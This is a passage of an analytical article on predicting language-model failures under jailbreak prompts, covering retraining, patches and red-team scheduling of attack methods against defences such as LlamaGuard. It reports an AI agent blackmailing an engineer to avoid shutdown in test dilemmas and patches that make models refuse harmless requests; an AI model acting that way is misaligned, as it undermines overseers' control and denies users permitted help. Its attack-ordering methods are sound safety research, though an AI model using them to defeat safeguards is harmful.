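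Models that shared only the initial weights or only the data order with another run correlated with it at 0.822 in both cases, against 0.823 for models that shared neither. To keep a failure profile, a developer therefore has to keep the pretrained weights, because the seed and the data are not enough to recreate the profile.

A profile is also distinctive enough to identify the run. For each of the 75 pretraining runs, the researchers took the profile of one post-trained model and looked for the closest match among the other post-trained models. The match came from the same run every time, and still did 98% of the time when they used only 50 random prompts. An outside tester could use this comparison to check whether a company has pretrained its model again, provided that the post-training is nearly the same.

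### The best template and the top tenth

Testers often want to know which template causes the most failures. The same one of the 91 templates ranked first on both models in 67% of pairs when only the post-training differed, but in only 27% when the models came from different pretraining runs on the same data. The tenth of prompts that caused the most failures in one model were much more stable as a group, based on comparing the second model's failure rate on them with the first model's own.

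| | New post-training | New pretraining, same data |
|---|---|---|
| Best template is still the best | 67% | 27% |
| Template loses a lead of 10 to 20 points over another | 2.2% | 25.3% |
| Template loses a lead of more than 20 points | 0.05% | 8.9% |
| Prompt that failed at least 9 times in 10 does so again | 75.0% | 60.9% |
| Failure rate on the top tenth, relative to the first model | 99.4% | 93.1% |

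The best template can lose its top rank if just one of the 90 others scores higher, and several may score almost as well. But a new pretraining run sometimes reversed even leads of more than 20 points, so near ties aren't the whole explanation.

The top tenth contains about 320 prompts, and their order doesn't affect the group's average failure rate. If a prompt's failure rate falls from 100% to 80%, it may rank lower, but the model still fails on it most of the time. Very large changes were rare. After a new pretraining run, only about 0.2% of prompts had a failure rate of at least 90% on one model and at most 10% on the other.

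Even after a new pretraining run, a tester with a budget of several hundred prompts can therefore start with the old top tenth, but rerunning only the old best template could easily miss the new model's worst weakness. The same applies to published rankings of attacks, which usually come from a single model.

The 93% is less impressive because failures were common. The judge marked 53% of all the models' attempts as failures, so a random tenth of the prompts would have scored at least 53% on the same measure. If the first model failed almost every time on its top tenth, the lift was about 1.9 on that model and 1.8 on the new one, so the top tenth kept roughly 85% of its advantage over random choice.

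It's unclear whether a top group would hold up as well when failures are rare. If only five of 3,000 prompts caused failures, there would be no large group to average over, and the result might be closer to the one for the best template.

### How often a model fails

Like AUC, these correlations don't depend on the overall failure rate, so Chang and colleagues analyzed the overall rates separately. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance between models, the pretraining run for 32% and the order of the post-training examples for 19%. The data recipe accounted for only about a seventh of the differences between profiles (3 of the 22 percentage points that the models don't share).

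So the data seem to affect how often a model fails more than where it fails, but this is much less certain than the correlations. The 95% interval for the data's share runs from 12% to 70%. With a second automatic judge, the data's share fell to 23% and the pretraining run's rose to 49%.

A single model's failure rate was typically 3.4 percentage points from the average for its data recipe, so two models pretrained separately on the same data would typically differ by about 5 points. When the researchers compared two recipes using one model from each, they got the order wrong 23% of the time, judged by the average of all six models per recipe. A developer who wants to know which training data make a model safer should train more than one model on each dataset.

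### Changing the safety data

The correlation of 0.984 applies to a very mild change, since both rounds of post-training used the same examples. A developer is more likely to repeat post-training because the examples have changed. Chang and colleagues tested this on one data recipe by replacing its 110,800 safety examples with the same number from other public collections.

Models that shared a pretraining run but had different safety data correlated at 0.558, compared with 0.81 for models from different pretraining runs with the same safety data. So a tester can't assume that an old predictor will still be accurate just because the developer kept the pretrained weights.

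Most of the change was on 2,000 prompts from one public collection, where the correlation fell to 0.390. The original safety data included nearly 50,000 training examples from that collection, and the replacement data included none. On the other 1,212 prompts, the correlation was 0.821, slightly above the 0.773 for different pretraining runs with the same safety data. The profile may therefore change most on the kinds of prompts that the old or new safety examples cover.

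### Errors by the judge

The judge, WildGuard, often labeled refusals as failures. Two of the researchers labeled 400 answers by hand without seeing WildGuard's labels. Their labels, weighted to represent all the answers, gave a failure rate of 30%, compared with 55% from WildGuard. WildGuard missed about 2% of the real failures, but nearly half of the failures it reported were not real.

Such errors could inflate the main result, because two models that share a pretraining run may word their refusals alike, and the judge may then mislabel both in the same way. To check, the researchers labeled 1,200 answers from four models by hand. Without the correction for sampling noise, pairs that shared a pretraining run correlated at 0.635 and other pairs at 0.479. The difference of 0.156 still supports the main result, though it is smaller than the 0.203 from the judge's labels on the same answers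 and its 95% interval is wide, from 0.036 to 0.294. The second automatic judge gave the same order across all 150 models, with correlations of 0.987, 0.842 and 0.815.

The lift calculated above is more sensitive to these errors. If the real failure rate is closer to 30%, a top tenth made up entirely of failures could have a lift above 3, and the study doesn't show how much of that lift would remain after a new pretraining run.

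### Ordinary mistakes

In studies of ordinary mistakes, pretraining doesn't always matter more than fine-tuning. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, pretrained ten copies of BERT, an early language model, at each of five sizes. They then fine-tuned each copy five times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Repeating only the fine-tuning changed 7% to 9% of the answers, and using a different pretraining run as well changed 10% to 11%, though overall accuracy varied by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. Most of the disagreement therefore came from fine-tuning.

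One possible reason is that BERT learns the whole task during fine-tuning, partly with newly added random weights. The post-training runs in the jailbreak study added no new weights and differed only in the order of the examples.

The type of input also seems to matter. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) reports that on ordinary test questions, models from different pretraining runs agreed only 1 to 2 points less often than models from the same run. On questions chosen to contradict a common pattern in the training data, agreement fell from 88% for models from the same run to 82% for models from different runs. Prompts written to get past safety training are probably more like the second group, since they are also meant to expose a model's weaknesses.

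*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, accuracy was mostly stable across seeds, but agreement on individual answers was only about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Larger models

The largest models in the jailbreak study have 1 billion parameters. On one data recipe, a new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.204 for models with 150 million parameters, 0.211 for 300 million and 0.171 for 1 billion. These drops don't show a clear enough trend to extend to models hundreds of times larger. Commercial developers may also have trained their models on many of the study's public prompts, in which case the remaining failures could follow a different pattern.

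The closest evidence at a larger size comes from *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), in which Madaan, Singh and colleagues pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their initial random weights. Overall scores were very similar. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, the models averaged 70%, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points.

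But models with similar totals can fail on different questions. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of two models with accuracies of 90% and 91%, which could disagree on anywhere from 1% to 19% of inputs. At 1%, the better model fails only where the other also fails, while at 19% they have no failures in common. A predictor trained on one model could therefore be nearly perfect for the other at 1% disagreement and useless at 19%.

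In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested models with 7 and 11 billion parameters for 32 human-like biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate. When they swapped the fine-tuning data between two pretrained models, the biases depended more on the pretrained model than on the data. Changing the fine-tuning seed made only a small difference. This fits the finding that models from the same pretraining run fail alike. However, the two pretrained models also differed in design and training data, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of repeating a pretraining run.

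The fine-tuning seed can have a large effect even on larger models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a model with 35 billion parameters that had an average score of 76.2 after fine-tuning with one seed and 68.7 with another. Its scores on logic questions were 56.2 and 35.6. The share of answers without the final line that the scoring program needs was 10% with the first seed and 41% with the second, which probably explains much of the difference. A predictor trained on the first version's mistakes would have had few examples of the second version's most common problem.

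## Moving from weaker models to stronger ones

A retrained model is about as capable as the old one, but developers usually replace a model with a better one, so the predictor has to learn from the failures of weaker models. Uesato and colleagues did this successfully for simulated agents, using weaker versions from the same training run. But a new language model may come from a different training run, or even a different developer, than the models whose failures were recorded.

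### Estimating a score from 50 questions

The most thorough test of predicting stronger models' performance from weaker models' results concerns average scores. In benchmark prediction, a tester runs a new model on a few questions and uses other models' results to estimate its score on the whole benchmark. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, law, medicine and image recognition. For each benchmark, it used the question-by-question results of 83 to 448 models.

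They divided the models into sources and targets in two ways. In the first, a random 75% of the models were sources and the rest were targets. In the second, the weakest half were sources and the strongest 30% were targets, which is closer to what a developer faces with a new model. Each prediction method could test a target model on only 50 questions.

The simplest method reports the model's average on 50 random questions. The method that did best in the one-pool split uses the source models to fit a regression that predicts a model's full score from its results on 50 questions. It tries 10,000 random sets of 50 questions and keeps the set that works best. GP-IRT draws on item response theory, a framework from educational testing that gives each question a difficulty and each model an ability. The table shows the average gap between the estimated and true scores, in percentage points.

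| Method | One pool, 50 questions | Weak predict strong, 50 questions | Weak predict strong, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Best learned method | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| GP-IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Corrected predictions (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

These are errors in average scores, not in predictions for single inputs, so a method could be 13 points off on the average and still rank the questions well.

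The best learned method probably failed because it had only learned from low scores. Such regressions pull their predictions towards the average of their training data. If the source models scored between 20% and 50%, and a new model gets 42 of its 50 questions right (84%), the regression will probably predict a much lower score on the full benchmark. Testing on 200 questions barely helped, because the predictions still came from a regression fitted to weak models.

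GP-IRT held up much better, perhaps because it can estimate a new model's ability as higher than that of any source model. But it was still no better than a random sample.

### Correcting predictions with a random sample

Only one method beat random sampling on average when weak models predicted strong ones. It is called augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), and statisticians already used it for other problems. It works as follows:

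1. Run the new model on a random sample of n questions.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the new model's result on a question from the source models' results on that question.
3. Predict the new model's result on all N questions and take the average.
4. Measure how far the predictions were off on the n tested questions, on average, and add that difference.

Let aᵢ be 1 if the new model gets question i right and 0 if not, and let âᵢ be the prediction. The estimated score is

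$$\hat{A} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{a}_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{tested}}\left(a_i-\hat{a}_i\right)$$

Because the sample is random, the second term equals, on average, the true score minus the average prediction. Adding it to the first term cancels the predictions and leaves the true score.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and the predictions average 70% over all of them and 68% over the 50 tested ones. The model gets 40 of the 50 right, or 80%. The predictions were 12 points too low on the sample, so the estimate for the whole benchmark is 70% plus 12 points, or 82%. This is 2 points above the plain average because the predictions suggest that the sample was slightly harder than the whole benchmark.

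If every prediction were 30 points lower, the two averages would be 40% and 38%. The correction would be 42 points, and the estimate would again be 82%. Predictions that are too low by the same amount on every question therefore don't change the estimate. But if the predictor gave every question the same score, the estimate would be the plain 80%. The predictor improves the estimate only if its scores reflect which questions are harder for the new model.

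The cancellation is exact on average only if the predictions don't depend on the sampled results. Zhang and colleagues fit the regression to the same 50 results they use for the correction, so the method guarantees only that the estimate approaches the true score as the sample grows.

The gain depends on how closely predicted and actual results correlate across questions. By the paper's formula, a correlation of 0.5 removes at most a quarter of the variance, which makes the typical error about 13% smaller. The measured reduction was 12.6% when weak models predicted strong ones and 30.4% in the one-pool split. So the weaker models' results helped predict which questions a stronger model would get wrong, but less than the results of similar models did.

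A larger random sample is a simple alternative. When weak models predicted strong ones, a plain average over 100 questions had an error of 3.1 points, lower than any method achieved with 50. In the one-pool split, the best learned method with 50 questions still beat 100 random ones, 2.7 points to 3.3. (Zhang and colleagues write that doubling the random sample wins there too, but their own figures contradict this.)

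*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) extends the approach to incomplete records, in which earlier models answered different questions. This makes old results easier to reuse, but the method still estimates scores and doesn't rank inputs.

### What similarity to weaker models measures

Zhang and colleagues also measured how similar each target model was to the source models. For two models with accuracies A₁ and A₂, let c_obs be the share of questions that both get right or both get wrong. If their errors were unrelated, this share would be

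$$c_{\text{exp}} = A_1A_2 + (1-A_1)(1-A_2)$$

and the similarity is

$$\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Similarity is 0 if two models' errors are unrelated and 1 if both models fail on exactly the same questions. Each target's overall similarity is the average of its similarities to all the source models.

Every method except random sampling, which doesn't use the source models, gave worse estimates for target models that were less similar to the sources. On ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, AIPW with 50 images beat random sampling with 100 on average, but it did worse for the least similar models.

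A gap in accuracy also lowers similarity, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a new model fails in unexpected places. If an old and a new model each get 90% of questions right, and both fail on the same 5.5%, they agree on 91% of questions. The agreement expected by chance (c_exp) is 82%, so their similarity is 0.5. A tester who runs the new model only on the questions the old one failed tests 10% of the questions and finds 55% of the new model's failures, a lift of 5.5.

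Now suppose the old model got only half the questions right, and the new model fails only on questions the old one got wrong. The models agree on just 60% of questions and c_exp is 50%, so the similarity is 0.2. A tester who runs only the questions the old model failed will find every new failure, but that is still half the questions, so the lift is only 2.

A weak model fails on so many questions that its failures don't narrow the search much. Records from several weak models help, because the tester can start with the questions they all failed. But the new model will solve some of those questions, and the tester can't tell which from a count of past failures, because they all have the same count.

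### Predicting weak areas from the nearest relative

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) predicted failures rather than scores, but only for groups of tasks. The study used 18 models and 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks. Saban kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four frontier models failed and sorted them into 25 clusters, mainly by which models failed them.

Saban then held out each model in turn, rebuilt the clusters from the other 17, and predicted which clusters the held-out model would fail more than half the time. Predictions based on the most similar model's results were the most accurate, with a mean AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.84 for the five most similar models and 0.74 for a majority vote of all 17.

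These results don't show that the method works for models stronger than the ones it learned from. Most held-out models had equally strong or stronger models among the sources, and Saban makes no claim about predicting much stronger ones. The five-model method reached AUCs of 0.95 to 1.00 on the six models that Saban ran through commercial services, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But all six passed between 59% and 64% of the tasks, so each had close equals among the source models.

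Saban chose the tasks with a filter that used four frontier models, and later held out these same models without redoing the filter. A task could therefore be in the test only because the held-out model had failed it. This probably matters little, because all four models had failed the same two thirds of the tasks that Saban kept.

The scoring is a bigger concern. All four frontier models supposedly failed 356 of 500 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge exam, and 453 of 500 short Python exercises, though models of this generation normally get most of both sets right. On one cluster of business questions, they failed 93% to 100% of the time, while Llama-3 70B, an older open model, failed 7%. Saban scored the commercial models' answers but took most of the open models' results from a public leaderboard. A fault in Saban's scoring would affect all the commercial models alike and make their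 failures look easy to predict from one another.

It is also unclear whether Saban used each held-out model's own results to identify its nearest relative. If so, a tester would have to run a new model on some of the tasks before making any predictions.

The clusters may be more useful for choosing those first tests. With 50 tasks spread across the clusters, the estimated order of a model's weak areas had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the true order. The correlation was 0.34 with random tasks and 0.64 with tasks spread evenly across the benchmarks. But with 100 tasks, spreading them across the benchmarks worked as well as spreading them across the clusters.

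### Whether stronger models fail alike

If capable models increasingly made the same mistakes, records from other developers' models would become more useful for predicting a new model's failures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choices would have matched 33% of the time. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

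Their regression also implies that two models from different companies, both one standard deviation above average in accuracy, choose the same wrong answer about 74% of the time. If one is above average and the other below by the same amount, the figure is about 58%. The extra agreement between strong models therefore doesn't help predict a strong model's wrong answers from a weak model's.

Models that often choose the same wrong answer can still fail on different questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, but 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. A list of one model's failures could therefore miss many of another's.

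In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring where models fail. They sorted 130 open models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on several measures, including Zhang and colleagues' measure, which depends only on which questions each model gets right. Similarity was only slightly higher on the hardest questions, so question difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

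But these comparisons are between models of about equal accuracy. They suggest that the best source for a new model is another recent model of similar strength, which a developer doesn't have if its new model is stronger than all the others.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that all 67 models tested, from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted a share of only 2.3%. These 17 problems would be an obvious place to start testing the next model, although a much stronger model may solve them.

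Errors in the benchmarks could explain part of these patterns. If an answer key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer is marked wrong, so they all appear to make the same mistake, and this would happen more often with accurate models. Faulty grading programs can have a similar effect. Chen regraded all the answers after finding that an earlier program had misjudged one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points. Testers who rank inputs by how many strong models failed them should therefore check the top of the list for bad questions.

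### Predicting single answers for a new model

When comparable models exist, their results can predict individual outcomes well. In the coding study by Shi and Assunção, the share of other models that failed an issue predicted whether a given model would fail it with an AUC of 0.92. Predicting where a particular model will differ from the rest is much harder.

Chen tested this with routers, programs that read a question and choose which of 15 models should answer it. Always using the best single model gave 90.1% accuracy on the test questions, and a trained router reached 90.6%. Two stronger trained routers did worse than the single model. A language model given each question and a summary of every model's strengths chose the same model every time. A perfect router would have gained about four percentage points, so the models did differ in which questions they answered correctly, but the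 wording of the questions gave almost no information about those differences.

This is less of a problem for a failure predictor than for a router, because the predictor can also use the difficulty that models share. But it suggests that a predictor trained on old models will mostly miss weaknesses specific to the new one, unless the tester adds some of the new model's results.

Another option is to have the new model predict its own failures. In *RPRA* (2026), researchers gave models a question and asked them to predict how an automatic judge would score their answer. Like the Gini score, this method doesn't rely on older models' failures, but its accuracy varied widely between datasets. Models trained to reason step by step often predicted more accurately, while smaller models were typically no better than random guessing.

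A predictor can also lose accuracy when the subject changes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of open models judge whether claims were true. They trained a detector on the models' activations to find false claims that both models had accepted. Its AUC was 0.82 on datasets like its training data, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new ones. A predictor applied to a stronger model may have both problems at once, because people tend to give stronger models kinds of task that older models never attempted.

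## After the failures that were found have been patched

Developers often patch a failing model by training it further or adding a filter. If testers used a predictor to choose where to look, the patch mainly removes failures that the predictor ranked highly. The better the patch works on those failures, the fewer testers can find with the same predictor afterwards.

### The same 10,000 inputs after a patch

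In the worked example from the start, the target model failed on 200 of 10,000 inputs, and the top 1,000 in the ranking contained 120 of those failures. Suppose a patch then removes 90% of the 120 failures but none of the other 80, which nobody found. The top 1,000 now contain 12 of the 92 remaining failures. Their failure rate is 1.2%, against 0.92% for all inputs, so lift has dropped from 6 to 1.3. The AUC of the two-score predictor drops from 0.755 to 0.515, which is hardly better than guessing.

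A developer who reruns the top group sees its failure rate fall tenfold, from 12% to 1.2%, but the true rate has fallen by only about half, from 2% to 0.92%.

Other patches could produce the same result in the top group:

| | Failures in the top 1,000 | Failures in the other 9,000 | Overall failure rate | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | 120 | 80 | 2% | 6 |
| Patch fixes only the top group | 12 | 80 | 0.92% | 1.3 |
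| Patch also fixes half of the other failures | 12 | 40 | 0.52% | 2.3 |
| Patch fixes 90% of failures everywhere | 12 | 8 | 0.2% | 6 |
| Patch fixes only the top group and causes 120 new failures elsewhere | 12 | 200 | 2.12% | 0.6 |

The last patch makes the model slightly worse overall, and a tester would now find more failures by choosing inputs at random than by following the ranking. But all four patches leave 12 failures in the top group, so a tester who reran only that group couldn't distinguish between the patches.

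Lift stays at 6 only if the patch removes the same share of failures inside and outside the top group. The drop to 1.3 comes from the failures the predictor missed. With a perfect predictor, the same patch would have left 20 failures in the top group and none elsewhere, so lift would still be 10.

A patch can also be so narrow that the predictor remains useful. If the patch fixes only the inputs that testers ran, new inputs of the same kind will still fail and the predictor will still rank them as likely failures. Something like this happened with the simulated driving agents of Uesato and colleagues, which passed every test case they had previously failed but soon crashed on new tracks that the predictor picked.

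Chance can make a patch look better than it is, even within the top group. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, received 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (a setting for how random the output is). Whether it refused, partly complied or complied changed at least once for 32% of the prompts. As with the simulated agents, some inputs that had failed would therefore pass on a rerun without any patch, so the developer should also rerun the unpatched model on the same inputs.

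### Why repeated tests stop finding bugs

Software testers have known about this problem for decades. In 1990 Boris Beizer wrote in *Software Testing Techniques* that every method of preventing or finding bugs "leaves a residue of subtler bugs" that the method can't catch. He called this the pesticide paradox, and testRigor, which sells testing software, used the name as the title of its article *The Pesticide Paradox*.

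The 80 failures outside the top group are this kind of residue. They are subtle only for this predictor, and a person or a different predictor might spot them easily. The comparison with pesticides is also loose, because insects evolve resistance, whereas these 80 failures were there all along. (Attackers who respond to a patch are closer to the insects.)

ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the basis of a widely used certificate for software testers, lists "tests wear out" as one of its seven principles of testing. Another is that defects cluster in a small number of components, which is why testers prioritize those components. The two principles apply at different times because a cluster stops being the best place to look once someone has fixed it.

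The syllabus recommends changing old tests and writing new ones, except for regression testing, which checks that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. The old top 1,000 inputs are still useful for this. Rerunning them after each update would show whether the 108 fixes have lasted, but it would not detect the 80 failures elsewhere.

### How far real patches reach

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2026) compares a narrow patch with a more general one. The test used fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas, with examples of good behaviour, reduced this only to 15%. Examples with better ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of them to about 1%.

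Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such patches risky because they make misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. Training on conversations in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma worked as well on the test with about a twenty-eighth as much text, even though the conversations were much less like the test. The resulting model also did better on a broad audit. Kutasov and colleagues still consider training on cases like the test sensible for a narrow problem, such as one specific way around the safety training.

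A patch can also make a model refuse harmless requests. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) collected 400 harmful answers from eight open models as targets for repair. For each answer, a language model wrote 19 variants of the harmful request, such as paraphrases and translations, and 10 harmless requests with similar structure or wording. A precise patch makes the model refuse all the harmful variants and still answer the harmless requests.

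Canesse and colleagues tested four methods that adjust a model's activations to make it refuse. Some patches that blocked the harmful variants well also made the model refuse many of the harmless requests, even when its score on the general knowledge exam MMLU barely changed. If needless refusals count as failures, this result resembles the last row of the table. A predictor trained only on harmful answers has no examples of needless refusals. It might still rank some of the refused harmless requests highly because they share words with harmful ones, but testers would find these failures only if their pool included harmless requests.

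Patches to the software around a model can have similar problems. *Harness-R1* (2026) had three AI systems each study ten of an agent's failures per benchmark and write a patch for the program that runs the agent. When the patches were tested on 1,270 other tasks, those from a system trained to write them raised the success rate by 8.9 percentage points. Patches from two frontier models lowered it slightly on average, with results ranging from small gains to sizable losses. A developer can't assume that a patch based on a few failures will help on other tasks.

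### Thirty safety tests in different orders

An added defence changes which tests find failures, as well as how many they find. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), published in October, reports an experiment with a fixed library of 30 safety tests, each a different method of trying to get a harmful answer. For each harmful request, the researchers tried up to five of the tests and stopped at the first hit, meaning a harmful answer. They compared four ways of ordering the tests:

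- by each test's past hit rate on 50 other requests
- by the judgement of a language model, GPT-4o, which received the past hit rates, the request, and descriptions of the tests and the target model
- by past hit rates, updated with fresh outcomes after each request
- by the language model's judgement, adjusted with fresh outcomes

They ran all four on three models, then on GPT-5.2 with three added defences. Backtranslation infers what request an answer responds to and checks whether the model would refuse that request. SmoothLLM runs several slightly altered copies of a request and compares the answers. LlamaGuard is a separate model that screens for harmful content. The table gives the percentage of requests with a hit on the first try and within five tries.

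| Target model | Past hit rates | Language model | Fresh outcomes | Language model and fresh outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92 / 99 | 92 / 99 | 86 / 99 | 92 / 99 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 59 / 90 | 59 / 90 | 50 / 87 | 55 / 90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 36 / 77 | 39 / 79 | 43 / 78 | 44 / 80 |
| GPT-5.2 with Backtranslation | 12 / 62 | 31 / 67 | 25 / 62 | 39 / 67 |
| GPT-5.2 with SmoothLLM | 27 / 51 | 27 / 54 | 26 / 55 | 28 / 55 |
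| GPT-5.2 with LlamaGuard | 3 / 19 | 5 / 28 | 5 / 25 | 14 / 35 |

The old ranking was hard to beat without added defences. Adding LlamaGuard cut its hit rate within five tries from 77% to 19%, and the fourth and fifth tries added no hits. The test that had been ranked first dropped out of the top ten, and the one that had been ranked seventh became the most effective.

Much of that fall is probably due to LlamaGuard working as intended, since even the best of the four orders reached only 35%. The outdated ranking accounts for at least 16 of the 58 points. That is still a serious error for a safety test, because a tester using the old ranking would have reported only a little over half as many hits as one using the best order.

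With Backtranslation, the old ranking scored 12% on the first try, against 39% for the best order, but nearly caught up within five tries. The tests that still worked were apparently near the top of the old list, though not first. SmoothLLM reduced the hits but hardly changed how the four orders compared, so the old ranking remained about as good as the alternatives.

GPT-4o's order did better than the old ranking with Backtranslation and LlamaGuard, although GPT-4o received no description of the defence. It was instructed to match the tests to each request and to put different kinds of test near the top. Variety may help when a defence blocks one kind of test completely. Ranking used 9,000 to 12,000 tokens per request, usually more than the tests themselves, although the system could reuse about 90% of the ranking input from one request to the next.

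The researchers tried a random order only without the added defences, so it's unclear whether the old ranking was still better than chance once LlamaGuard was added.

### Updating a ranking from fresh outcomes

The method in the "fresh outcomes" column is Thompson sampling. It represents what the tester knows about each test's hit rate as a Beta distribution, which spreads probability over all rates from 0 to 1. The distribution has two parameters, α and β, which work like counts of hits and misses, and its mean is α/(α + β). For a test with a past hit rate of p, the starting values in *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* are

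$$\alpha = 5p + 1, \qquad \beta = 5(1-p) + 1$$

The past record therefore counts as only five results, no matter how many there were. Adding one hit and one miss keeps any test from starting at exactly 0% or 100%. Each new hit adds 1 to α and each new miss adds 1 to β.

Suppose test A had a past hit rate of 80% and test B had one of 40%. A starts with α = 5 and β = 2, for a mean of 5/7, or 71%. B starts with α = 3 and β = 4, for a mean of 43%. The developer then adds a defence, and A misses five times in a row. Its β rises to 7 and its mean falls to 5/12, or 42%, just below B's. If the past record had counted as 50 results, A would have needed 50 misses in a row to fall below B.

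Before each request, Thompson sampling draws a random value from each test's distribution and sorts the tests by those values rather than by the means. Tests with few results have wide distributions, so they sometimes rank first and get tried. This lets the tester discover that a low-ranked test has become effective, but it wastes some tries when the old ranking is still right. Those wasted tries probably explain why fresh outcomes lowered first-try hits on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemma-4-26B.

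New test results also helped when the tester had no past record. On GPT-5.2 without added defences, Thompson sampling without past hit rates had a hit rate of 40% on the first try and 64% within five tries, compared with 5% and 19% for a random order. The old ranking had 36% and 77%, so the past record mainly helped in choosing the later tries.

Updating is much slower when failures are rare. In the patched example, the predictor still gives the top group a 12% failure rate, so the tester expects about six failures in 50 tests. At the new rate of 1.2%, there are 0.6 on average, and the tester soon notices that something has changed. But learning which kinds of input are now the riskiest would take thousands of tests, because the rest of the inputs fail 0.9% of the time and 50 tests of either group usually produce no failures.

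### Updates that break what used to work

A negative flip is an input that the old version of a model handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. A list of the old version's failures can't contain any, because the old version passed them all. A ranking of inputs by predicted risk of failure might still place them fairly high if the old version only just got them right.

Sheng and Lu tested this by ranking the old version's correct answers from least to most confident. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro, the ranking predicted negative flips with an AUC of 0.74 to 0.84 across five ordinary updates. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, the AUC was 0.44 to 0.64, though each update had only 10 to 17 flips. For the much larger step from Llama 2 to Llama 3, the AUC on MMLU-Pro was 0.30, so the flips tended to be questions on which the old model had been confident. Reusing old confidence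 scores therefore seems reasonable for minor updates on multiple-choice questions, but not for code or a much stronger model.

They also tried other signals, including the new version's confidence and how much its output differed from the old version's. No signal worked best on every task and update, and combining them rarely helped. On MMLU-Pro, the new version's confidence predicted flips with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85 among questions that the old version got right, but only 0.59 to 0.63 among all questions. This drop matters less to testers looking for any failure, because many of the extra low-confidence questions are probably ones that both versions get wrong. Those don't count as flips, but they are still failures of the new model.

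Some apparent flips are only chance. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked the old and new versions of two models 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each, and counted a change only if it was larger than random variation would normally produce. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points from Llama 3 to 3.1 and by 2.8 points from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, yet accuracy fell reliably on 10.3% of the questions for Llama and 12.7% for Qwen. For Llama, comparing just one answer from each version missed 42% of the reliable changes, and 25% of the changes it did show were not reliable.

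Cacioli adds that Qwen had no more declines than randomly swapping the version labels could produce. Swapping the labels on a question seems to turn a decline into an equally large improvement, so the check mainly shows that declines didn't outnumber improvements, not that the declines were noise. Among the Qwen questions that reliably changed in either direction, the median change was nine answers out of ten, which is far too large to be luck.

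The questions where Llama's results changed were almost unrelated to those where Qwen's did, with a correlation of 0.11. Llama got worse at physics and Qwen at law. So a record of what broke in one company's update is little help in predicting what will break in another's.

### Whether refusals stay similar within a model family

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, a May 2026 audit of 21 open models, Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a company's models largely keep the same safety behaviour from one generation to the next. They measured how often each model refused harmless prompts and how often it gave harmful answers, and found both rates more stable within the Llama and Qwen families than between them.

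The evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. With so few generations to compare, neither difference between the families was statistically significant (p = 0.07 for refusals and 0.14 for harmful answers). The detailed results also show large changes within the Llama family. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look risky, Llama 3 8B refused 11.1%, Llama 3.1 8B refused 3.7% and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B refused 0.3%. On ToxiGen, a test about hate speech, refusals of harmless prompts rose from 6.6% for Llama 2 to 17.1% for Llama 3, then fell to 8.6% for Llama 3.1. The written comparison gives only the 6.6% and 8.6% figures, which makes the family look steadier than it was.

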